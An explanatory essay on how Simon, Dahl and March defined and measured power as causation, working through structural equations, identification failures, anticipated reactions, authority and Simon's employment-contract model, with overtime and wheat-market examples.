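# Power as Causation: Simon, March and the Doubt Whether Power Explains Anything

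## What question were Simon and March trying to answer?

Herbert Simon and James March wanted to know how an observer can tell, from what people do, who has power over a decision and how much. Power, in the social sciences, is the ability of one person, group or institution to affect what others do. Writers on politics have relied on the idea since Plato, but few before the middle of the twentieth century tried to define it closely enough to measure it. In 1953 Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed reading "A has power over B" as "A's behaviour causes B's behaviour". March, his colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, developed the proposal, but by 1966 he doubted that power explained much about how groups choose.

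In this report, influence means the actual effect of one agent's behaviour on another's behaviour or on an outcome, and power means the ability to have such an effect, whether or not anyone uses it. The political scientist William Riker drew much the same distinction when he called power "potential cause" in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964). Writers in the 1950s used the terms more loosely. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, and March used "influence" in a sense that Riker took to be roughly the same as power.

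### Who runs the city?

The motive for measuring power was partly scientific. March (1955), in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, treated political science as a branch of the science of human behaviour. On this view, many political facts result from people's decisions, and March expected theories of lawmaking, price setting, consumer choice and propaganda to have much in common. Such a science needs terms that two observers can apply to the same decision and agree about, and "power" was not yet such a term.

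The other part was a quarrel about American democracy. In 1953 the sociologist Floyd Hunter published a study of Atlanta, under the pseudonym "Regional City", and concluded that a small group of leaders made the key decisions there. Three years later C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* that a small and fairly cohesive set of corporate, political and military leaders dominated the whole country. Dahl and other "pluralists" thought instead that many competing groups shared power, with different people prevailing on different issues. In *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science* (2007), G. William Domhoff, a sociologist who sides with Hunter and Mills, reads Dahl's article as the start of the pluralist counterattack. He points out that Dahl criticised Hunter's study without naming Hunter or his book.

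Hunter collected lists of leaders from civic organisations, the chamber of commerce, newspaper editors and others, then had a panel of judges (14 well-informed people, according to Domhoff) pick out the top names. Rice (1982), in *Who Rules in Local Communities*, collects the objections to this "reputational" method. The plainest is that it measures opinions about power. Dahl objected, more narrowly, that Hunter's informants chose ten names from a list of forty as the leaders they would want for an unspecified project before the community. If the question had distinguished local taxes from schools and from efforts to attract industry, the informants might have named different people each time, so their answers cannot show whether Atlanta had one ruling group or several.

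Victor Jones and Herbert Kaufman, two critics whom Rice cites, made a more basic objection. They said Hunter had not shown that Atlanta would have run any differently without its elite. Answering them requires evidence about cause, which well-informed opinion does not directly provide, however much of it there is.

Domhoff defends the reputational method. He reports that its results usually overlapped with those of other methods, and that Clarence Stone, who returned to Atlanta decades later and studied actual decisions, largely vindicated Hunter. Rice mentions another study of the city, by Kent Jennings, that found pluralism. But even if Domhoff is right about Atlanta, in defending the method he treats reputation as something that tends to go along with power, without saying what power is.

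Lists of resources run into a similar difficulty. A president of the United States has patronage to hand out, a veto, access to the national electorate and perhaps charm. Dahl called such things the base of a president's power, and he called the base "inert" because someone has to exploit it before anybody's behaviour changes. Two presidents with the same veto may get very different results from the same Senate. We can therefore compare power by comparing bases only so far as the bases let us infer how other people would respond. If we could observe the responses directly, we would not need the bases for that purpose. Pluralists made much the same objection to Mills's evidence about wealth and high office, since a person in a key post might be a figurehead. Domhoff finds that far-fetched as a general account of the business leaders who have served in American cabinets. He may well be right,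 but he is still inferring their effect from their position.

### Dahl's definition

Dahl began with two examples. In the first, a man stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they do. Nobody would credit him with power over the traffic. In the second, a policeman at an intersection orders drivers to turn when they would have gone straight ahead, and they obey. The policeman has power because what the drivers do depends on what he does. In Dahl's formulation, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do".

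To turn this into a quantity he compared two probabilities. Let *w* be some act of A's and *x* some response of B's. Then

$$M = P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does } w) - P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does not do } w)$$

where the vertical bar means "given that" and *M* stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. His example was a student called Jones. Left alone, Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. The professor's power over Jones's holiday reading, by means of that threat, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

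*M* is 0 when the act makes no difference to the probability of the response, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does *x* after A's act and never does it otherwise. It can also fall below zero, which Dahl called negative power. A father has negative power if his request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming when the boy would otherwise have stayed at home. The measure applies to a particular act and a particular kind of response (the "scope" of the power), so it does not give a single figure for how powerful someone is, and Dahl thought no such figure was possible. A professor can make ten students turn up for a Friday examination, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl saw no valid way of combining the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability to decide whether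 the professor or the police have more power.

He added two conditions. A's act must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between A and B. The timing condition matters in practice. Suppose a company's top officials comply at once whenever its president announces a new policy. The president looks powerful until an investigator learns that the head of the sales department had first proposed each of those policies to him.

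Dahl knew that all of this sounds like a description of cause and effect. He wrote that he would "quite deliberately" avoid the possible identity of power with cause, because philosophers since Hume had not settled what a cause was. Simon instead accepted that power and cause were the same, and set out to define "cause" precisely enough for the definition to be usable.

Dahl probably did not escape the idea of cause. When he told the story of Jones, he asked the reader to assume that nothing else relevant to Jones's reading had changed. The story depends heavily on this assumption, which is itself about causes.

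### A manager, a subordinate and a backlog

A manager sometimes asks a subordinate to work overtime. Three things vary from week to week, and each is a variable, a quantity that can take different values. *B* is 1 in weeks when orders have piled up and 0 in other weeks. *R* is the number of overtime hours the manager requests, and *H* is the number the subordinate works. Suppose that

$$R = 4B$$

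$$H = 0.5R + 3B$$

The manager requests four hours when there is a backlog and none when there isn't. The subordinate works half of whatever he requests, and in backlog weeks she also works three hours of her own accord.

These are structural equations. Each states how other variables set the one on the left, and whoever writes it assumes that it will still hold when someone changes those other variables. *B* is exogenous, meaning its value comes from outside the model, while *R* and *H* are endogenous, meaning the model determines them. Unlike the sides of an ordinary algebraic equation, the two sides of a structural equation are not interchangeable. The second equation can be rearranged as *R* = 2*H* − 6*B*, which fits the figures for every week but is false as a structural equation, because a subordinate who stays an extra hour to finish a crossword does not cause the manager to request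 two more hours.

An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the other structural equations unchanged. If head office, as a trial, tells the manager what to request regardless of the backlog, the first equation no longer applies but the second still does. In a quiet week, raising the request from zero to four hours raises the overtime worked from zero to two hours. In a backlog week, it raises overtime from three hours to five. The causal effect of a four-hour request is therefore two extra hours of overtime in either case. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, last week there was a backlog, the manager requested four hours and the subordinate worked five; if he had requested nothing, she would have worked three.

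In the office's ordinary records, she worked five hours of overtime in every week with a request and none in every week without one. Estimating the manager's influence from that comparison gives five hours, when the true figure is two. Dahl's measure can be even further off. If the response is "works at least three hours of overtime", its probability in the records is 1 when the manager makes a request and 0 when he does not, so *M* is 1, the highest possible value. Yet his request never changes whether she works at least three hours. In backlog weeks she would work three hours unasked, and in quiet weeks she would work only two even if he asked for four.

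Dahl's proviso that nothing else has changed would rule the comparison out, because the backlog has changed. But the proviso sits in the story about Jones and not in the formula. March gave a warning of the same sort from the politics of the day. The premiers of Hungary and Romania seemed to act in step, he noted, and March did not think this enough to show that either influenced the other. (He left the reader to think of Moscow.)

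### Defining, measuring, explaining

The idea that power is causation contains at least three claims, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting another.

One claim is that power can be defined as causation. On this definition, "the manager has power over the subordinate's hours" means that the manager's behaviour has, or would have, a causal effect on them. We can test this definition against cases. Dahl's example of the swimming son is a hard case because the father's request certainly causes the boy to leave, but Dahl conceded that people do not ordinarily call that power. A defender of the definition can accept this odd result or add a condition, such as that the person causing the effect must want it, though Dahl kept intent out of his measure of power.

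Another claim is that power can be *measured* as causation. This claim could fail even if the definition is sound, because the data may not separate one cause from another. In the office records, requests and backlogs always arrive together, so the request could account for two of the five hours and the backlog for three, or either could account for all five. More weeks of the same records would not settle it. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine the causal quantity, however large the sample.

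Dahl met the problem when he, March and a third colleague, D. Nasatir, ranked 34 United States senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They wanted to know how a bill's chance of passing changed when a senator worked for it or against it. Nobody had kept records of such work, so they used each senator's own vote as a sign of it. Dahl saw that a senator who took no position in advance, guessed which way the majority would go and voted with it would rank at the top, even though the Senate had power over him. He called this the problem of the chameleon. A senator who always followed one powerful colleague would also rank as high as that colleague without influencing anyone.

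Dahl ended the article with an argument between two imaginary scholars. One wants to drop the general concept of power because in practice every study has to use a different makeshift measure. The other replies that without the concept nobody could say what was wrong with those measures. Dahl gave the second scholar the last word. The chameleon is a good argument for that side, because we can recognise the ranking as a mistake only if "power" already means something other than a high score.

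The remaining claim, that power helps to *explain* outcomes, does not follow from the other two. Anyone who knows the equation for *H* can work out the subordinate's hours from the request and the backlog. Adding that the manager has power over her may only restate the 0.5 in other words, unless it brings in something the equation leaves out. March eventually doubted this claim, and one could share his doubt while thinking Simon's definition entirely correct.

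The question is a practical one for artificial intelligence. Suppose that a firm uses an AI system to recommend purchases, and that engineers list the system's causal effects, such as how spending shifts when a recommendation changes and how often staff drop a supplier after a warning from the system. This list may leave out something that the word "power" captures, such as unused ability. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue with Hayward about power in cases such as discriminatory housing, Steven Lukes argues that agents can have power they never exercise. A record of past effects would miss such power. The engineers could add how the system would affect the firm's spending under interventions that nobody has yet made, but they would have to decide which interventions to consider. Lukes also thinks that people look for power partly to assign responsibility, and it is less clear that a longer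 list of effects would let them do that.

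## How did Simon define power as a one-way causal relation?

Herbert Simon set out his formula for power, "A's behaviour causes B's behaviour", in his 1953 article "Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power". The formula depends on what "causes" means. Simon had been thinking about that question alongside the economists of the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago whose members wanted to tell causes from correlations in economic data. He defined cause using formal logic in "On the Definition of the Causal Relation" (1952) and using equations in "Causal Ordering and Identifiability" (1953).

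Strictly speaking, Simon defined influence rather than power. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia article on the research, notes that Simon, like Dahl, objected to inferring power from a potential that A might never use. His definition is also very broad. It covers a robber with a gun, a doctor with advice and a manager with an order, because all three can change what somebody does, although people comply for quite different reasons.

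### Why not correlation or time order?

We usually think of power as running one way. A policeman directs drivers, but they don't direct him. So if power is causation, causation must have a direction too. Correlation has none, because if overtime is correlated with requests, requests are equally correlated with overtime. Logical implication has a direction, but it isn't the direction of causation. "If it rains, the wheat grows" is logically equivalent to "if the wheat doesn't grow, it hasn't rained", but the wheat's failure to grow doesn't cause the lack of rain.

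Simon defined power as a one-way causal relation without the usual requirement, which Dahl adopted, that causes come before their effects. Fennell (2005), in *A Philosophical Analysis of Causality in Econometrics*, connects this choice with a dispute among economists in the 1940s and 1950s. Some wanted to model only sequences of events in time, while others wanted to model markets in equilibrium, where price and quantity settle together and neither comes first. A definition based on timing would not apply to equilibrium models. Another reason to avoid timing is that people in politics often act on what they expect a powerful person to want, before that person has done anything.

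Simon also wanted a definition that strict empiricists could accept. David Hume had argued that we observe one kind of event regularly following another, but never a necessary connection between them. In 1913 Bertrand Russell proposed replacing the notion of cause with mathematical functions, which physicists already used. On Fennell's reading, Simon agreed with Hume about observation but thought the notion of cause too useful to give up, so he made it part of the theory. Causal orderings, he wrote, "are simply properties of the scientist's model", and we find them by looking at how the model's equations fit together.

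### Ordering a set of equations

Simon's example was wheat. Poor growing weather leads to a small crop, and a small crop leads to a high price. Let *w* be the inches of rain in the growing season, *c* the crop in millions of bushels and *p* the price in dollars a bushel. With invented numbers, the model might be

$$w = 10$$

$$c = 3w$$

$$p = 8 - 0.1c$$

Simon's procedure applies to a set of linear equations that we can solve for all the variables, provided that no equation follows from the others. We first look for the smallest group of equations that fixes the value of every variable in it. Here that is the weather equation by itself. The crop equation alone has two unknowns, so it can't fix their values. The weather and crop equations together fix both variables, but they are not the smallest such group because the weather equation alone fixes its own variable.

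Next we put *w* = 10 into the remaining equations, which become *c* = 30 and *p* = 8 − 0.1*c*, and search again. The crop equation now fixes its own variable, so the crop comes second in the order. Putting *c* = 30 into the last equation gives *p* = 5, and the price comes third. The causal ordering is

$$\text{weather} \rightarrow \text{crop} \rightarrow \text{price}$$

Simon called the groups that turn up at each round "complete subsets" of order zero, one, two and so on. One group directly precedes another if we had to substitute a variable from it in order to solve the other. Rain directly precedes the crop but not the price, because *w* does not appear in the price equation, so rain affects the price only by way of the crop. "Exogenous" and "endogenous" become relative terms in this scheme. The crop is endogenous to the equation that fixes it and exogenous to the price equation, which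 takes it as given. (Where we can solve two equations only together, as with supply and demand, the procedure gives no order between their variables.)

The ordering depends on the whole set of equations, not on how we write any one of them. We could write the crop equation as *w* = *c*/3, with rain on the left, and rain would still come first because the weather equation would still fix it alone. The ordering doesn't depend on dates either. Rain falls before the harvest, but we didn't use that fact to get the order.

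### From an order to an action

The same steps work for the manager who requests overtime when there is a backlog. For a backlog week the model is

$$B = 1$$

$$R = 4B$$

$$H = 0.5R + 3B$$

where *B* is the backlog, *R* the hours the manager requests and *H* the hours the subordinate works. The backlog equation stands alone and comes first. Substituting *B* = 1 gives *R* = 4, so the request comes second, and substituting both values gives *H* = 5. The backlog directly precedes both the request and the overtime, and the request directly precedes the overtime. So the manager's behaviour is a cause of the subordinate's, and in Simon's sense he has power over her hours. We never needed her hours to work out his request, so she has no such power over him.

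The ordering gives the direction of the influence, and the coefficient 0.5 gives its size. One variable can precede another in the ordering and still have no net effect on it. Suppose that each hour the manager requests adds half an hour to the subordinate's total, but also annoys her into dropping half an hour of the overtime she would have worked unasked. His request still precedes her hours in the causal ordering, although changing it leaves her total the same. Fennell points out that Simon allowed for such cancelling out by claiming only that changes early in the order make a difference later "in general".

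The equation for *H* shows how the subordinate would respond even to requests the manager has never made. So although Simon's formula concerns actual effects, his equations also describe the manager's ability. His objection to inferring power from unused potential is perhaps best read as a point about evidence, because someone who knows only the manager's job title does not know the equation.

Simon's logical definition of 1952 gives the same order without arithmetic. It starts from sentences about conditions, sentences about what an observer sees, and laws that connect them. Suppose there are two laws in a week with no backlog. Under the first, if head office has told the manager to request four hours, he does so. Under the second, if the subordinate has promised to work half of whatever he requests, he requests four hours if and only if she works two. The second law is symmetrical, so it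 cannot by itself make the request the cause. But the first law alone determines whether he makes the request, while it takes both laws to determine how long she works, so the request comes first in the causal order.

In this scheme the request is not sufficient for the overtime, which also requires her promise. Fennell cites Nancy Cartwright's demonstration that Simon's causes fit the philosopher John Mackie's analysis. Mackie held that what we call a cause is usually one necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect, and that other sets might also have been sufficient. So on Simon's definition, the manager can have power over the subordinate's hours without being the whole explanation of them.

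### Equations with the same solution

The main objection is that the causal ordering seems to depend on which of two equivalent sets of equations we write down. In the set "*x* = 1, *y* = 2*x*", the procedure solves *x* first, so *x* causes *y*. In the set "*y* = 2, *x* = *y*/2", it solves *y* first, so *y* causes *x*. Yet both sets have the same solution, *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, and we can derive either from the other by ordinary algebra.

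Fennell calls this the conceptual equivalence problem. He illustrates it with a model in which the price of a good causes the demand for it. A few lines of algebra turn this into a model in which demand causes price. The two models are mathematically equivalent, but an official who wants to change demand by changing the price needs to know which one is true.

The problem is just as bad for power. From the equations for the office we can derive *H* = 5*B*. If we combine this with *B* = 1 and the rearranged overtime equation, *R* = 2*H* − 6*B*, the procedure yields a new ordering, in which the backlog causes the overtime and the overtime causes the request. Under this ordering, the subordinate has power over the manager. Both sets of equations fit every week in the office's records perfectly.

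### Mechanisms that change one at a time

Simon's reply was that each equation has to stand for a separate mechanism, which someone could alter while the others stayed as they were. He imagined an experimenter, or nature, with direct control over the coefficients in the equations and only indirect control over the variables. Once we ask what would happen if somebody set one variable from outside, the two short sets of equations stop being equivalent:

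| | Nobody interferes | Somebody sets *x* to 3 | Somebody sets *y* to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1, *y* = 2*x* | *x* = 1, *y* = 2 | *x* = 3, *y* = 6 | *x* = 1, *y* = 10 |
| *y* = 2, *x* = *y*/2 | *x* = 1, *y* = 2 | *x* = 3, *y* = 2 | *x* = 5, *y* = 10 |

Suppose a new contract makes the subordinate in the office more willing, so that she works three-quarters of the hours the manager requests. In the original model we change one number. The overtime equation becomes *H* = 0.75*R* + 3*B*, and in a backlog week she works six hours. In the rearranged model we have to change both equations, to *H* = 6*B* and *R* = (4/3)*H* − 4*B*. One contract would have to alter two supposedly separate mechanisms at once, by exactly matching amounts, which is a good reason to think that the rearranged equations do not describe separate mechanisms.

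Some changes are less informative. If head office tells the manager to request two hours instead of four, we need to alter only one equation in either model. In the original, *R* = 4*B* becomes *R* = 2*B*, and in the rearranged one, *H* = 5*B* becomes *H* = 4*B*. An observer who saw only the new figures could not choose between the models. She could if she also knew that head office had changed the manager's instructions without directly changing the subordinate's hours, but that is already knowledge about causes. Leamer (1985) describes it as a basic conclusion of the Cowles group that causal inference requires a model and some prior notion of the direction of causation.

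So Simon's definition is partly circular. It gets causes out of equations only after somebody has decided which equations stand for separate mechanisms, and a mechanism is already a causal notion. Fennell makes a related point when he insists on calling the result of the procedure a "formal" order. It reflects where the variables appear in the equations, and it has no causal content until somebody interprets them. I think the circularity would matter a good deal to a philosopher who hoped to reduce causation to something else. A political scientist needs less than that. To test whether the manager has power over the subordinate, she needs to know what would count against the claim, and Simon's reply gives her an answer: her hours stay the same when somebody changes his instructions and nothing else. (Riker later pressed a different worry, about the variables that any such model leaves out.)

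Simon and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher developed the reply in "Cause and Counterfactual" (1966). They argued that finding the causal ordering of a system amounts to identifying its mechanisms, and they used the ordering to interpret counterfactuals. A counterfactual contradicts something we know, so we have to give up some of our other beliefs to make room for it, and logic alone does not determine which. Suppose again that the manager had requested nothing in last week's backlog. If we keep the overtime equation and the five hours the subordinate actually worked, we must conclude that the backlog was larger. If we keep the backlog instead, we get three hours of overtime, as before. Simon and Rescher used the causal ordering to decide which facts to keep. The backlog comes before the request and the overtime comes after it, so we keep the backlog and let the overtime change.

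### How close is this to Pearl's interventions?

In *Causality* (2000), the computer scientist Judea Pearl made intervention central to a general theory of cause. He represents an intervention on a variable by replacing the equation that normally determines it with a chosen value. The table of *x* and *y* follows this rule.

By 1953, Simon had most of the ingredients of the later interventionist theory of causation. His equations stand for mechanisms, one mechanism can change while the others hold, and the change affects only variables later in the order. *Herbert Simon's Causality*, a historical essay on his years at Carnegie, makes intervention the basis of his definition: X causes Y if changing X alters Y but changing Y does not alter X. I think this reads a little too much of the later theory into him. We can work out Simon's ordering on paper, without manipulating anything, and he brings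 in intervention when he explains what the equations mean. He also typically had in mind a change to a coefficient, such as a manager requesting two hours per backlog instead of four, whereas Pearl's operation removes the request's dependence on the backlog entirely.

The approach associated with Pearl also differs from Simon's over where the direction of causation comes from. In Pearl's approach, an investigator starts with a graph whose arrows already run from causes to effects. The economist Stephen LeRoy observes that most economists have not taken to this, and he guesses that they are uncomfortable about where the arrows come from. Economists derive their models from assumptions about preferences, endowments and markets, and these derivations contain no arrows. Simon's procedure does derive arrows from equations, but it gives the right arrows only if it starts from the right equations.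 Simon therefore has to explain how he knows which mechanisms are separate, just as Pearl has to explain where his arrows come from.

Economists did not build much on Simon's causal language at the time. Fennell reports the economist Kevin Hoover's explanation that this was because Simon had treated causal order as equivalent to the conditions for identification. Econometricians could state these conditions without mentioning causes, and after Simon's paper they generally did.

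### When the response comes first

In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described what he called the law of anticipated reactions. B may do what A wants because B expects a reward or a punishment, even though A has done nothing to demand it. Dahl's rule that A's act must come before B's response gives either the wrong answer or no answer in such cases.

Suppose that the subordinate stays late on Thursday, though nobody has asked her to, because she expects the manager to complain on Friday if she doesn't. Let *W* be the hours of overtime he wants, *E* the hours she expects him to want, *H* the hours she works and *C* the number of missing hours he complains about:

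$$W = 2$$

$$E = W$$

$$H = E$$

$$C = W - H$$

She stays late on Thursday and works two hours, so the manager has nothing to complain about on Friday. When we apply Simon's procedure to all four equations, his wish comes first, then her expectation, then her hours and finally his complaint. His wish is a cause of her hours even though the first visible thing he might do comes a day later. Someone who watched only their behavior and assumed that the earlier event must be the cause would conclude that she influenced him. That is true, since he keeps quiet because she stayed late, but it leaves out his influence on her.

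On Simon's definition, an observer should look more at what changes when something else changes than at what happens first. If a new manager wants three hours, and the subordinate soon starts staying for three without his saying anything, her hours depend on what the manager wants. They don't depend on it if she stays for two hours whoever is in charge. It also helps to vary her expectation separately, as when a colleague wrongly tells her that the manager now wants four hours. If she then works four, her expectation affects her hours, but the influence is the colleague's. The manager's wishes affect her only so far as her beliefs about them change when his wishes change.

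This way of handling anticipated reactions does not quite fit Simon's wording, which mentions A's *behaviour*, because a wish is not behaviour. Complaints the manager made last year could count as the cause if they taught the subordinate what to expect, but this does not work for a new manager who has not yet complained to anyone. *Interpersonal Power* reports that Jack Nagel changed the definition in 1975, narrowing power to the effects of A's preferences on B. His definition fits the overtime example better than Simon's does.

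Even preferences may be too narrow a choice of cause. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1963 that B may hold back from doing something because B knows what A *could* do, without any view about what A will do. According to *Interpersonal Power*, Zelditch and Ford confirmed this in 1994. A subordinate might never propose a change to the rota because she knows the manager could dismiss her. To detect this effect, an observer would have to take away the manager's right to dismiss people and see whether proposals began to appear. Simon's equations could include such a variable, but the cause would then be the manager's ability to dismiss people, whether or not he ever uses it.

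## When does one party accept another's decisions without judging them?

People at work often carry out decisions without judging them. Herbert Simon called this authority. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) wrote that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets someone else's decision guide his behaviour, "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision". A year later he made this definition central to *Administrative Behavior*, his book on how organisations make decisions.

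Simon gave the example of a fireman whose officers decide whether he fights a fire with a two-inch hose or an extinguisher. He uses what they tell him to use. If an officer instead points out a live cable, and the fireman sees the danger of using water and reaches for the extinguisher, the officer has still influenced him, but by persuasion, because the fireman has judged the choice on its merits. Simon's broad 1953 definition of power covers both cases.

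### Who sets the limits?

Simon took much of his account from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who published *The Functions of the Executive* in 1938. Barnard imagined ranking all the orders a person might receive by how acceptable the person would find them. The person would refuse some outright, hesitate over others and carry out the rest without question. Barnard called this last group the person's "zone of indifference", which Simon renamed the "zone of acceptance".

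On this view, the person who obeys determines how far authority extends. Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, quotes Barnard's argument that people accept a communication as authoritative only if they believe, when they decide, that it is compatible with their own interests on the whole. An employer can widen the zone with higher pay or the threat of dismissal, but both work by changing what the employee is willing to accept. Raith also quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought that authority is more limited when employees can leave easily. A manager in a town with one employer can presumably ask for more than a manager of the same rank in a city full of jobs.

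The zone also varies with the subject. A line officer who follows the accounting department's rules for requisitions accepts that department's authority only over requisitions. Simon used this case to argue against the maxim that each subordinate should have only one boss, which he thought no actual organisation had ever followed.

According to *Barnard's Regret*, nearly two decades after his book Barnard doubted that he should have relied so much on authority, and came to believe that moral responsibility might be a more powerful guide to what people do in organisations. The article proposes replacing self-interested indifference with "ethical acceptance", under which a person could refuse an order because it would wrong somebody else, even if she would lose nothing by obeying it.

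### A contract that leaves the task open

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, used a mathematical model to explain why anyone would agree in advance to take orders. Someone who sells a chair does not usually care what the buyer does with it, but a worker cares a great deal what an employer does with her time. She still signs a contract that leaves much of this open. 鵜野 (2020), in *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか* ("How does an employment contract differ from a sales contract?"), a review of Simon's model, compares this to signing a blank cheque.

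Under what Simon called a sales contract, the worker agrees to do a particular task *x* for a wage *w*. Under an employment contract, she agrees to a wage and a set of tasks *X*, called her zone of acceptance, and the employer later picks a task from it. A sales contract is the special case in which the zone contains a single task.

Simon wrote the satisfaction of the employer (*S*₁) and of the worker (*S*₂) as

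$$S_1 = F_1(x) - a_1 w$$

$$S_2 = F_2(x) + a_2 w$$

*F*₁(*x*) is what the task is worth to the employer. *F*₂(*x*) is what it is worth to the worker, and it is zero or negative because work is a burden. The positive numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂ convert the wage into satisfaction for each of them. If they sign no contract, both satisfactions are zero. When we multiply the first equation by *a*₂ and the second by *a*₁ and add them, the wage cancels out:

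$$T(x) = a_2F_1(x) + a_1F_2(x)$$

*T* is the joint surplus, and the wage only divides it. If a contract yields less than the largest possible *T*, another contract with a suitable wage would make both parties better off. Rational parties would therefore choose the contract with the largest expected surplus and bargain over the wage.

If the employer and worker knew what every task would be worth, they could name the best one and sign a sales contract. Often they don't know, because the employer's needs change. With a sales contract, they must choose the task that looks best on average. With an employment contract, the employer waits until he knows the values and then picks the task in *X* with the highest *F*₁. He considers only his own interests because they have already agreed on the wage.

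Suppose that business can be in one of two equally likely states, that *a*₁ and *a*₂ are both 1, and that there are three possible tasks:

| Task | Worth to the employer in state 1 | Worth to the employer in state 2 | Cost to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 11 | 9 |

A contract for task A is worth 6 to the employer on average and costs the worker 1, so the surplus is 5. A contract for task B yields a surplus of 3. If the employer can choose between A and B, he orders A in state 1, for a surplus of 9, and B in state 2, for a surplus of 7. The average is 8. The gain over fixing A comes entirely from state 2, where switching to B is worth 8 more to the employer and costs the worker 2 more. This gain shrinks as the future becomes easier to predict. If state 1 had a probability of 90%, fixing A would yield 8.2 and leaving the choice open 8.8.

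If the zone also includes task C, the employer orders C in state 2 because it is worth 11 to him and B is worth only 10. He gains 1 and the worker bears 6 more, so the surplus in that state falls from 7 to 2, and the average surplus from 8 to 5.5.

The employer, too, does better with a contract that forbids him to order C. At a wage of 5 with only A and B in the zone, he gains 5 on average and the worker gains 3. Adding C raises her expected cost from 2 to 5, so she needs a wage of 8 to do as well as before, and his average gain falls to 2.5.

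The employer could instead promise to take the worker's costs into account. If he kept the promise, he would never order C, and the zone would need no limits. But Simon saw nothing in the contract to hold the employer to his promise once they had settled the wage. An employer would have a reason to keep it if he expected to renew the contract and if workers accepted lower wages from employers they trusted.

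Simon also allowed for contracts that leave some matters to the worker. The parties should write a matter into the contract when their interests conflict sharply over it and they can predict it well. When they can't predict it, they should leave it to whichever of them has more to lose from a bad choice.

### Do employers abuse the choice?

*Use and Abuse of Authority* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, 2012) reports an experiment with much the same structure as the example. A participant in the role of employer offered another participant, the worker, either a sales contract or an employment contract. One task cost the worker nothing, another cost her 40 points and a third cost her 130. The 130-point task always brought the employer the most revenue but was never the efficient choice. The payoffs imply an average surplus of 100 from naming the best single task in advance, 160 from ordering the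 efficient task in each state, and 80 from always ordering the 130-point task.

Employers announced in 98.2% of the employment contracts they offered that they would not order the costly task, but the announcement was not binding. When participants could not recognise one another from round to round, employers ordered the costly task about half the time. Workers began to turn employment contracts down, and the share of these contracts settled at around 40%. When participants kept fixed identities and could form lasting relationships, employers abused the choice much less, and employment contracts made up more than 80% of contracts concluded. In a further treatment, the rules forced employers to impose the costly task 80% of the time, and employment contracts quickly became rare.

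These results fit Simon's reasoning about trust, although half the employers treated strangers fairly, which his self-interested employer would not do.

Simon's explanation of why employment exists is weaker. He compared employment with a contract signed before anyone knows the state of business, but Raith points out that a firm could also hire a contractor afresh each time. In the example, if the firm and the contractor both knew the state, the values and the costs, they would agree on A in state 1 and B in state 2. They would reach the same surplus of 8 and have no reason to settle on C. Raith concludes that markets can adapt to changing needs as well as authority can. In his model, bargaining fails when each side hides what the work is worth or costs. An employee in the model differs from a contractor mainly in having promised to be available at an agreed wage.

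The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz went further in 1972 and denied that employers had any special authority. They argued that an employer can tell a worker what to do only in the sense that a customer can tell a grocer what to sell him. Raith replies that an employee who refuses breaks an agreement and may lose a job worth keeping, so employers have to pay somewhat more than the minimum that would compensate the employee for the work to secure obedience. Bartling and colleagues add that the grocer runs no risk of an abusive assignment. In both replies, the difference between an employer and a customer is causal, because it depends on what would happen if the worker refused and what the employer could make her do if she obeyed.

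### Obedience does not reveal the limits

The zone changes what a causal account of power has to include. In the earlier overtime example, each hour the manager requested added half an hour to the subordinate's total. Suppose now that she works whatever he requests up to a limit *L*, and refuses altogether if he asks for more:

$$H = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } R \le L \\ 0 & \text{if } R > L \end{cases}$$

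where *R* is the request and *H* the overtime she works. If her limit is four hours, raising the request from two hours to four adds two hours of overtime, while raising it from four to six removes all four. No single coefficient can describe the manager's influence.

If he knows her limit, he will probably never ask for more than four hours. His records will then show perfect obedience, as they would if her limit were ten hours or if she had none, which is another failure of identification. To find the limit, someone has to make a request that she might refuse. But an outrageous request may change what she will accept from him afterwards.

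The same records can hide her influence on him. If her limit fell to three hours and he found out, he would start asking for three, and she would have changed his behaviour without refusing an order.

Even when she obeys an order to stay late, she may do so because she can see the backlog and agrees that somebody has to deal with it. To find out whether she accepts his authority, in Simon's sense, an observer has to see whether she obeys orders she would have rejected on their merits.

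### Does a predictable commander have power?

Mueller argues in *Power and Profit in Hierarchical Organisations* that power depends on uncertainty, and that a commander whose reactions everyone can predict has no real power. His example is a gunman who demands a wallet. If the victim knows that the gunman will shoot him whatever he does, or won't shoot in any case, the demand gives him no reason to hand over the wallet. Mueller is right about that, but he also denies power to a gunman who will certainly shoot if the victim refuses and certainly won't if he complies, such as a programmed robot. In his view, the victim makes the real decision and the robot merely carries out its program.

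This does not follow on a causal definition. The victim's reason to comply depends on how much complying lowers his chance of being shot. Complying doesn't lower it at all if the gunman will shoot regardless, but with the robot it lowers it from 1 to 0. If we unload the robot's gun and tell the victim, he keeps his wallet, so the threat has a large effect on what he does. Uncertainty is essential only to a bluff, where the gunman would not shoot and gets the wallet because the victim doesn't know that.

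The robot lacks discretion. Mueller's argument works better for an office where rules determine every order a supervisor gives. The supervisor's orders still cause the subordinates to act, but anyone who wants to change the orders has to change the rules, so it makes sense to look for power among the people who write them.

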